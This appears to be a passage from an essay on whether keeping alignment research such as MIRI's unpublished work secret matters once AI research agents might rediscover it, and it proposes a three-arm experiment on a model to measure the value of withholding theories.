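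One LessWrong writer argued in 2026 that AI's mathematical results had been "conceptually stale", meaning that they laboriously combined known methods. The writer was discussing earlier results, including one on the equations of fluid flow, not the Riemann proof. Even if the description was fair, it may not stay so for long. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for companies to slow down.

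A more direct test is possible. Another commenter suggested training a model on data that leaves out general relativity, giving it one textbook on the subject and asking it to do research at the level of a graduate student. To measure the value of secrecy, a developer could do the same with a less famous theory and compare three copies of the model:

- One copy gets only the general field of research.
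- Another also gets the question that the theory answers.
- The last gets a short account of the theory itself.

If the first copy finds the theory, withholding similar work gains little. If only the last copy makes progress, leaks matter and secrecy could delay the advance considerably. If the second copy does nearly as well as the last, the value is mostly in the question, and hiding the answer protects little once people know what to ask. Running the test on a frontier model would be expensive, and a smaller model might fail only because it is weak.

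Less controlled evidence would also help. Reports from developers that their agents had built important methods from neglected papers would strengthen the case for secrecy, while reports that the agents kept producing new theory with no source in the literature would weaken it. MIRI could also give an open-weight model a description of a problem and see whether the model reproduces MIRI's unpublished results. It could run the model on its own computers, so no AI company would see its notes.

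The result might not favour further secrecy for the programme that failed in 2020. Anyone can already give an AI system the problems that MIRI made public in 2018, such as how to replace gradient descent or limit the optimisation inside an optimiser. MIRI may have kept more precise questions private, but much of what remains secret is probably attempted answers. A capable research agent is more likely to reproduce those answers than to think of the questions.
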